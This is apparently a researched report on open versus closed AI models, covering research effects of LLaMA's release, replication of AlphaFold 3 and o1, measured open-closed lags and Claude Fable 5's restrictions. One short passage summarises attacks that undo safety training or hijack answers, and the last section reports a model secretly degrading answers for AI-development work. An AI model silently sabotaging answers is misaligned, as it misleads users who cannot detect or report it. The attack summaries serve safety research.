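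### A rise in activity on GitHub

Habibi (2025), an economist at Bocconi University in Milan, measured what language-model researchers did next on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub dates every contribution, including code changes, reviews of other people's changes and bug reports. Papers and patents appear too long after the work to link it to a single event in a field that was changing every few weeks.

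Habibi counted people as language-model researchers if they had contributed to the code behind papers on language models. He compared them with contributors to 20 popular software projects with no direct connection to AI. Other AI researchers would have been a closer match, but LLaMA could have affected their work too. Habibi excluded Meta's employees and any researcher with no contributions in the weeks before the release, which left about 6,400 researchers and 4,800 other programmers.

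For each person and week, Habibi calculated

(*c* − *c̄*) / *c̄*,

where *c* is the number of contributions that week and *c̄* is the person's weekly average before the release. Somebody who used to make 10 contributions a week and then made 15 scores 0.5, a rise of 50 per cent. Everyone's score averages zero before the release, so the difference-in-differences estimate is the gap between the two groups' average scores afterwards. Habibi repeated the main estimates in *Essays in Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a revised doctoral thesis. They cover 21 weeks around the release but leave out the first week after it.

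| Rise in researchers' GitHub contributions | Basic estimate | Allowing each group its own trend |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 120% | 134% |
| Academics | 135% | 145% |
| Company researchers | 89% | 113% |

The standard error for all researchers implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 82 to 159 per cent. The estimates for company researchers are much less precise, and the one that allows for separate trends is not significant at the 5 per cent level. Academics seem to have responded more, but the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

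Researchers' activity fell in the first week, which Habibi attributes to time spent trying out the new model. It then rose for several weeks before levelling off. The rise began at about the time of the leak, so it may be due more to unrestricted copying than to the access Meta had approved. Habibi's estimates of the increase range from 40 to 140 per cent, depending on the time window and method.

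An increase of 120 per cent would mean that one release more than doubled the total GitHub activity of thousands of people, including those who never used LLaMA. That is hard to believe, and the way Habibi measured activity may have inflated the figure. If a researcher made one contribution in the ten weeks before the release, an average of 0.1 a week, a single later week with three contributions would count as a rise of 2,900 per cent. A few people who had been almost inactive can therefore raise the average for the whole group. Habibi also found an increase using raw counts of contributions, so the measure did not create the effect.

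Habibi found a more believable increase, of about 37 per cent, using a narrower measure: changes to publicly visible code, which other people can read and build on. The increase was clear among academics but not statistically distinguishable from zero among company researchers. If the 37 per cent is right, public coding would have been about 27 per cent lower without the release (1 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.73). That is close to the 23 per cent loss in the mouse study, but this may be a coincidence, because the mouse study counted citations of particular mice and Habibi counted everything a researcher did in public.

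### Did LLaMA cause it?

Language-model researchers were already becoming more active, relative to the comparison group, in the weeks before LLaMA's release. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT three months earlier, and the whole field was expanding. The trend adjustment in the table accounts for a steady rise. Habibi also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison-group members whose earlier activity had moved like that of the language-model researchers. Neither method changed the result much. But both use past activity to estimate what would have happened without the release, so they could miss growth that would have sped up anyway.

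OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, 18 days after LLaMA. Habibi therefore repeated the analysis with daily data from 30 days before Meta's announcement to 17 days after it. The increase was smaller but still significant. This rules out GPT-4's release as an explanation, but the window includes only about ten days after the leak, which is hardly enough time to finish a project.

How the researchers were chosen is a more serious problem. Habibi gives no cut-off date for the papers whose contributors count as language-model researchers. Suppose a programmer did little on GitHub before 2023, took up language models that spring and published code with a paper that summer. If that paper put the programmer in the sample, the data would show a sharp increase in activity after February whether or not LLaMA was the cause. The comparison group, chosen for work on established software, would contain few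 such newcomers. Habibi requires every researcher to have contributed something before the release, but that excludes only people who had contributed nothing.

GitHub activity is also an uncertain sign of progress. Programmers have to adapt existing tools to each new model, and each adjustment counts as much in the data as a new training method. Habibi points out that the technology improves only once if researchers merely swap an older open model for a better one, but can go on improving faster if the release also leads them to do more research. More activity is consistent with more research being done, but 21 weeks of data cannot show whether the extra work produced anything lasting.

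Habibi is cautious about claiming causation, partly because there are no data on which researchers used LLaMA. Habibi set out to show that a release can stimulate research, not to measure by how much. The estimates make it more likely than not that access to LLaMA increased research, especially in universities, but they do not show whether the increase was closer to 10 or 100 per cent.

The result might also differ for the models that developers withhold. Habibi compared 86 models on a widely used test of general knowledge, scored out of 100. A model that beat the best available open-weight model by 10 points was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to have open weights itself. Researchers might do more with the weights of a model far ahead of the rest than they did with LLaMA, or they might do less, because few groups could run such a model.

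Nobody seems to have repeated Habibi's test on a later release of weights. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier analysis of how US bond yields move when companies release AI models to include open-weight models. Bond yields reflect what investors expect of the economy, so they don't show whether research speeds up. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied PyTorch, a software library for building AI models that Meta handed over to the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, they found a notable increase in contributions from companies, especially chip manufacturers. Habibi found an effect in the same direction. But PyTorch was already open and the handover changed who controlled it, so it was more like moving cell cultures to a public repository than releasing something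 withheld.

### Work that requires the weights

Withholding model weights could reduce the total amount of research, and it makes some kinds of research impossible. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examines which kinds.

They chose eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 to Meta's Llama 3 of 2024, and read the most-cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. They then read about 200 papers on closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found 137 that had used one. The table shows what researchers did in the papers on open-weight models. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers did several of these things.

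| Use of the model | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training it further for one task or subject | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examination | Studying the numbers and processes inside it | 27% | In a very limited form |
| Compression | Shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware | 27% | No |
| Modification | Changing its design, for example to handle longer texts | 16% | No |
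| Continued pretraining | Adding broad knowledge, such as another language | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining a text model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how it runs on particular chips | 1% | No |

Researchers who used closed models almost always just prompted them, sending text and studying the reply. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 did this. In a separate search, Miller and colleagues found eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's service. Customers could upload up to 512 megabytes of data and adjust a few settings, but they couldn't see how the weights changed. OpenAI had cut the limit from one gigabyte during the study, so a group that had planned a project around the old limit would have had to change its design.

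Some of the 258 papers introduced methods that spread far beyond the models on which they were first tested. In 2021 two Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a new task without changing most of its weights. Their paper has more than 4,000 citations. The following year a university team used GPT-2 to test FlashAttention, a now widely used method that lets models handle long texts faster. At least seven other papers in the sample relied on it. GPT-2 was far behind the best models by then, but researchers developing methods can often make do with a weak model as long as they can change it.

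Safety researchers need the weights only for some questions. A group in Singapore used them to find which layers of a model were critical to its refusal of harmful requests, then edited those layers to make the model harder to trick. Another team used a model's internal calculations to design images that controlled its answers more than 80 per cent of the time. But researchers needed only OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that a handful of harmful training examples could undo the safety training of GPT-3.5, and that even a harmless dataset weakened it. Outsiders can therefore demonstrate a failure in a closed model, but they usually cannot trace its cause inside the model.

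The sample cannot show how much research would disappear without open weights. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so the shares in the table cover only work that needed the weights. Without open weights, some of these researchers would also have worked on something else. In 87 per cent of the papers at least one author worked at a university, which fits the idea that open weights help groups that cannot train a large model themselves. But academics also publish more than companies do, and Miller and colleagues think this is probably the main reason for the high share.

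Most of the models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion weights, so one chip or a small cluster could run them. None came with its training data, so a researcher who wanted to know whether a model had learned a bias from particular texts could examine the bias in its weights but could not look up the texts. To check the texts, researchers need models such as OLMo, whose developers also publish the data.

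### What a closed model can prove

It is often unclear what the results of prompting a closed model are evidence of. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, the first being that a developer can change a hosted model at any time. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

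A hosted product may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model. If one company's product is better at arithmetic than another's, a researcher might conclude that its training method is superior, even though the better product may just have a calculator attached. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and they see no reliable way round it unless the developer hosts the bare model.

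Closed products also usually withhold the probabilities that a language model calculates for every possible next word, and supply only the text. Researchers normally use these probabilities to judge how confident the model is, for example in a medical diagnosis. They can ask the model how sure it is, but its answer may not match the calculated probability. The practical loss varies. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers estimated confidence by prompting alone, and their method was not significantly worse than methods with full access, although they said that the missing probabilities would have helped.

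How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to establish. One example is enough to prove that a model can do something. If a closed model suggests a solution that anyone can check, such as a program that passes its tests, it does not matter which version produced it. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for both purposes. They think comparisons between closed models could be sound in principle, but only if the developer solved the problems of changing versions and hidden parts. They rule out closed models entirely for research on a model's internal mechanisms, and think even open weights are sometimes insufficient without the training data or code.

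This argument is about which conclusions are justified, not how many published results are wrong. It also does not mean that researchers should always choose an open-weight model. Someone who studies how ChatGPT answers medical questions needs ChatGPT, with its filters and hidden instructions, because that is what patients use. Open weights do not guarantee repeatable results, since chips and software can change a model's output. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record the download date and computing set-up and, if possible, keep a copy of the weights.

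### Which models researchers choose

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for those whose research used language models, excluding any that only mentioned the models or used them as writing aids. The search found 157,446 such articles published between January 2023 and June 2026.

Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. Multi-family papers often compare models and include both open and closed ones for breadth, so single-family papers are better evidence of what researchers prefer. GPT's share of single-family papers fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0 per cent, and half of that was Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

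More than half of the single-family papers in 2026 still used GPT, Gemini or Claude. The lack of weights evidently did not stop these researchers, though it may have limited the questions they asked. The 44 per cent is an upper limit on the share of work that needed weights, because researchers can use an open-weight model just to prompt it, often through a company that hosts it.

Llama's share of the single-family papers peaked at 12.0 per cent in 2025 and fell to 8.6 per cent in 2026. In papers that used several families, its share fell from 58.7 per cent in 2024 to 41.3 per cent in 2026, while Qwen's reached 62.1 per cent, almost level with GPT's. Developers who adapt models have also shifted toward Chinese models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, a summary of Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, reports that 63 per cent of new fine-tuned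 models were built on Chinese ones. Researchers apparently treat open-weight models as substitutes and switch when a better one appears.

Papers from Chinese institutions accounted for 44 per cent of the growth in open-weight use since 2023, although they made up only about a quarter of the sample in 2026. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that the odds of using an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high for these papers as for others. If the chance for other papers were 30 per cent, for example, the chance for these papers would be about 49 per cent.

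Researchers at Chinese institutions did not use more open-weight models from other countries, as they should have if they valued openness for its own sake. In 2026 the adjusted chance of choosing a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1 per cent for papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2 per cent for papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, it was 15.0 per cent and 18.5 per cent. Dunivin concludes that researchers choose models for a combination of performance, price, language and access, though the data cannot separate these motives.

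The national comparison is less certain than the overall trend. Dunivin could identify an author's country for 77 per cent of the single-family papers but for only about 40 per cent of those that used Qwen in 2026. Many of the papers with no identified country have authors with Chinese names, so the study may understate China's contribution to the growth.

These researchers' access to weights depends on why companies release them. Habibi expects a company to release weights when it has many products that would benefit from outsiders' improvements and its model is not far ahead of what is already available. Chinese laboratories have another reason, because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Releasing the weights lets them use the computing power of outside companies that host the models, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.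 That reason would weaken if the laboratories obtained enough chips to serve their customers themselves.

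## How quickly withheld AI models are matched: AlphaFold 3, OpenAI's o1 and the open-closed lag

Researchers who use open-weight models readily switch to a better one, so the harm from withholding a model depends partly on how long they must wait for an equivalent. That wait can be measured fairly precisely for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of how biological molecules fit together, and o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. Several groups set out to match each of them and published what they built.

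### AlphaFold 3

A protein's function depends largely on its shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape, and its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with one another and with other molecules. DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2, but it withheld both the code and the weights of AlphaFold 3 when it published the model in *Nature* on 8 May 2024.

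Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 on a DeepMind website, but only for non-commercial work. They could not use the site to predict how a protein would behave in the presence of a potential drug, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* news story reprinted by Human Progress. DeepMind said this arrangement balanced research access and commercial interests. Its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

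Ten scientists protested in a letter to *Nature* that the AlphaFold 3 paper's level of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website" but too low for a scientific paper. By 28 May the letter had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported that one of the paper's reviewers had asked for the code and not received it. *Nature* replied that its editors consider biosecurity in such cases, and that the paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms. The protesters expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort".

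DeepMind soon promised academics a downloadable version within six months, and released the code on 11 November. Goddard (2024) wrote in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a post to a University of California mailing list, that the code was for non-commercial use only and that anyone who wanted the weights had to apply and wait two or three days for approval.

Other groups had already started building their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 on 9 September 2024, four months after the *Nature* paper. It reported a success rate of 77 per cent on a standard test of placing small molecules against proteins, compared with the 76 per cent DeepMind had reported for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 on 17 November, reporting similar accuracy, and they published their training code and allowed commercial use. The Chinese companies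 Baidu and ByteDance also built versions. OpenFold, a consortium of academic and company researchers, released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, almost 18 months after the paper.

The developers measured these scores themselves, and a tie on one test does not establish equal quality for every kind of molecule. Independent comparison was difficult at first. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* notes that researchers could use AlphaFold 3 only through the website during the 2024 round of a regular blind contest in predicting protein structures. "It's hard to evaluate a computational product without seeing the raw information," the computational biologist Stephanie Wankowicz told Science News for *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

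The protesters' forecast that replication would take months was about right for a well-funded start-up but too optimistic for the consortium. DeepMind had described its method and withheld only the working program and the trained weights, so its rivals mainly needed engineers and computing power. At least five groups then did much the same work in parallel, a kind of duplication that the patent studies could barely detect. The terms of the November release also gave them a reason to continue, because companies still could not use AlphaFold 3 commercially, much as they could not use Celera's genes without a licence. The chair of OpenFold's executive committee, for example, works for a drug company.

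### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1 than DeepMind had about AlphaFold 3. It released a preview on 12 September 2024 with high scores in mathematics and programming, but did not explain how it had trained the model. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before each answer, but OpenAI showed users only a summary, partly to protect its competitive position.

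The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days or about 4.3 months later. Anyone could download the weights, and DeepSeek published a paper describing its method. It had started from an ordinary language model of its own and set it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model made a batch of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward *r*, which in simplified form is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek then adjusted the weights according to

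(*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the average reward in the batch and *s* is its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The adjustment makes attempts like the right ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason at length, because it learns to do so when longer reasoning leads to more right answers. For the final version DeepSeek added readable examples and further rounds of training, and it did not release the training data.

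By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released only in December. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and o1 scored 75.7 per cent.

Other comparisons put the match later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, averaged several benchmarks that mattered at the time, on a scale where the best score of the period is 100. R1 was 12.1 points behind. DeepSeek's revised R1 of May 2025 closed that gap, 8.5 months after o1's preview. On the index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the revised R1 scored 142.2 and o1 142.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Outsiders therefore waited about four months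 for a model that matched o1 in its best subjects and about twice as long for one that matched it overall.

### How the secrets got out

When OpenAI released o1, rivals could see from its scores that training a model to reason at length was worth the money. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and Google released one in December. Cloutier and colleagues describe a recurring cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others work out the main idea, reproduce it and catch up. The speed of the response to o1 fits that account, although some of these companies had probably started work before they saw o1.

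Published work had already pointed toward o1's approach. In 2023 OpenAI researchers published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step in its reasoning, and the company hired Noam Brown, who was known for game-playing programs that plan ahead. By mid-2024, Cloutier and colleagues write, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models spend more computation on each answer. DeepSeek later published its own method, and within five months Alibaba and Mistral had both released open-weight reasoning models.

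Independent discovery is hardest to establish, but there is one good example. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, and described a similar method. Both companies rewarded correct final answers and did not use the step-by-step grading that OpenAI's paper had suggested. Neither could have copied the other's paper, so they discovered the method independently, but both knew from o1's scores that such a method existed.

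Staff also take what they know to new employers. Two researchers who had worked on LLaMA left Meta and co-founded Mistral in 2023, and by December the company had released one of the strongest open-weight models of the time. Meta had published LLaMA's design, so this is evidence that expertise moves quickly, but not that secrets do. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, had scored seven points below the four-month-old o1 on the index. A year later its Muse Spark was within three points of the best model on the market. Meta had also spent heavily on computing power in the meantime, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from the new staff.

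Distillation differs from these routes because it lets a developer copy what a closed model does without finding out how its makers built it. The developer sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, because the developer's model learns more from the reasoning than from the final answer.

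Observers disagree about how much distillation contributes to catching up. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as one reason why no secret lasts. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), agrees that it helps Chinese companies but does not expect new restrictions on it to determine how far behind they are. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models at hacking, which is consistent with distillation playing a limited role. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain the shortfall. This could be because closed models refuse many requests to attack software, which leaves few answers to copy.

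### Measuring the open-closed lag

Single cases such as R1 may be unusually fast or slow, so several groups have estimated a general open-closed lag. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for chance, it recalculated the models' index scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

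This rule is generous to open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind if catching up requires an equal or higher score. Under that stricter rule, the average lag would be six months instead of four. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, but the one-month difference between the earlier and later averages is smaller than the two-month difference between the rules.

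Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and the stricter kind of rule. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
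| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Most of these models were two to six months behind at release, and the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model.

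The lag grows between releases, which helps to reconcile Raschka's figures with Epoch AI's daily average. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, 100 days before those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If nobody had released a better open-weight model in between, the lag would have grown from 95 days to 195, averaging 145. Researchers who need the strongest available weights face a lag closer to that average than to 95 days.

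A third approach compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could. The length for closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a ratio of 1.74, or 2 to the power 0.8, is a lag of 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

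It is not clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each, and conclude that the time has halved with each era. The latest halving depends on which closed model they start from. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues say most experts regard as the start of the current era. But open-weight models took 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same tests, and this is only about 30 per cent less than the time for o1. Three eras is also very little data for establishing a trend.

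### Tests that developers have not seen

The lag is longer on tests whose questions are private. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, and its questions may end up in the training data. In spring 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. These figures come from about 110 comparisons across 17 benchmarks, each measuring the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a particular score, such as 40 per cent. By this measure, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 and has grown since.

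Some of the difference may come from how evaluators run the private tests. To keep the questions secret, they often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and a faulty set-up can lower those models' scores. OpenAI also had access to some questions from one private mathematics benchmark, which could have made closed models look better. Both problems would exaggerate the lag.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's V4 Pro itself, on rented chips. It chose its tests before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. It found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's published figures implied a gap of about two. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before V4 Pro.

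| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Public | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | Private | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly private | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | From a university's platform | 32% | 71% |

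The public tests in the table are also the easier ones, and two models that both score above 90 per cent cannot differ by much. CAISI allowed for this with a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3^2.3, or about 12.5 times, as high. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The eight months therefore represent a large practical difference. They measure how far one Chinese model trailed American ones, and a different open-weight model might have done better.

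Hacking is a good test of the lag on difficult work because governments follow it closely. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored about the same as the leading closed models of March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The newest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), compares a model whose weights came out in November with a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

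Overall, the evidence suggests that open models lag closed ones by about three to five months on public benchmarks and six to nine months on tests that developers cannot easily prepare for. Researchers who work on unfamiliar problems probably face the longer lag.

### Why the lag is not the effect of secrecy alone

Even if the leading companies published all their methods, open-weight models would still trail, because their developers have less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, a figure it calls speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, about one eleventh as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Lambert finds it surprising that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given this difference in computing power. He attributes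 the close race to the open laboratories' abundant talent, sufficient computing power and greater focus on benchmark scores.

Money and computing power do not guarantee a short lag either. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, but its Ergo model was 175 days behind at release, the longest lag in Raschka's table. Closed developers also trail one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026. Google, which has its own chips and its own secrets, released a model that tied with it on Epoch AI's index six weeks later, on 13 October. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the same Claude model on the Artificial Analysis index after nine weeks. This is a single case measured on two different indexes, but it suggests that much of an open-weight model's lag is the time any competitor needs to catch the leader.

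Companies add to the measured lag when they release the weights of their weaker models but not their best ones, even if they have no secrets for others to discover. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150.0. The 9.2-point difference was larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models in 2026, and it had nothing to do with what OpenAI knew, since it made both models.

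Access to customers may become a larger advantage than secret methods. Lambert expects companies with popular products to improve their models by learning from the work people do with those products, which outsiders cannot reproduce by reading a paper. He also expects Chinese developers to have trouble raising money, and thinks this would affect their models three to nine months later. In either case the lag could grow without any increase in secrecy.

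Open developers also shorten the lag by learning from the closed models they are chasing, through distillation and published scores, so part of their speed depends on the leaders' decision to sell access. The lag might also be longer if the leaders learned as much from open models as open developers learn from closed ones, since the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too and have more computing power to apply them.

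The measurements also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, by which time its developer may have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues report a delay of 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and estimate a delay of 114 days for a recent Anthropic model. Open developers also spend time testing their models, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag. But the lag could be much longer than any of these figures for a model that is never released, because rivals would not see its scores or answers and might not know that it existed.

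## Claude Fable 5: a hosted model limited for AI development, then withdrawn for 18 days

Most outsiders waiting for an open-weight model to match the leading model can still pay to use the leading one, and many AI researchers use such models to write code and run experiments. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with limits on how much it would help anyone build a rival model. Three days later a US government order made it unavailable to everyone. The limits are an unusually explicit example of a developer restricting a research tool to avoid speeding up others, and the order was close to a natural experiment in losing access to one.

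### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use, but with extra safeguards. If a request concerned hacking or biology, or looked like an attempt at distillation, a filter passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

The model's system card, a 319-page safety document, described another safeguard that the launch announcement left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post published the next day, reproduces the original wording. The safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The examples were software for the first stage of training, systems that spread training over many chips, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests,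 but Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user, by altering the request, adjusting the model's internal calculations or applying a little extra training.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The limits could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If they sent an average amount of traffic, that share would be at least 30 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that train models probably send far more than the average, so the true share is likely to be lower.

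Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company limited the model's use for AI development because it feared speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks but might lack similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms. A spokesperson later cited national security, telling *Fortune* that the company did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their chips and erode an American advantage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026: *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

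Researchers protested at once, and within two days Anthropic apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses. A robust visible safeguard therefore takes longer to build, while an invisible one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes, the company said. Anthropic now called this the wrong trade-off. It kept the restriction but said it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as with hacking and biology. By Anthropic's reasoning, the visible version may catch more innocent requests, so the estimate of 0.03 per cent may no longer hold.

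### The dispute over the limits

Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the problem was hard, the model was weak or Anthropic had interfered. Researchers also could not report mistaken restrictions, because they would not know about them. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best available model with his own model-building work. He credited Anthropic with a quick correction but thought the correction had not fully restored trust.

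Even after the limits were made visible, it was unclear what they covered. Safety research often involves training models, and the forum post reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author spoke to could tell whether their projects would trigger the limits, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. This evidence is anecdotal, but Celera's unclear terms had a similar effect on academics.

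Users also complained about work outside Anthropic's examples. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026), SemiAnalysis said the model was degrading its work on running AI models on graphics chips. After the change, a reader of the forum post reported that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader still thought the answer was good, and would not have spotted the switch without the notice.

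Other critics thought the limits would entrench Anthropic's lead, since its own staff could keep using the unrestricted model. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, instead proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier development, and that everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

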